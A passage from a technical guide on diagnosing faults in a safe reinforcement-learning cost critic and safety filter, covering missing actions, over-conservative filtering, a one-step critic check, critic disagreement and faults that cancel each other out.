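| Missing actions | Errors are concentrated on actions with few records | Count nearby records; force the action in a simulator |
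| Overcaution | Danger is too high, the filter often steps in and reward stalls | Remove the safety margin and retrain; let blocked actions go ahead in a simulator |

Another check is to train a copy of the cost critic with γ = 0, so that it predicts only the next step's cost. Discarded violations and uncorrected balancing distort this copy too, but time limits don't because it never uses a future term. If the copy is accurate and the full critic's estimates are too low, the engineer should look at how the full critic handles episode endings and bootstrapping.

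Disagreement between critics can indicate actions missing from the training data. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), a typical failure on a pole-balancing task followed a sharp rise in disagreement, which suggests that the safety policy had little training on the states and actions involved.

Faults can also cancel each other out. If half the falls are missing from the log and a safety margin doubles every estimate, the average looks right until someone removes the margin. The engineer should therefore correct one fault at a time and run the final test on episodes not used to diagnose the faults.
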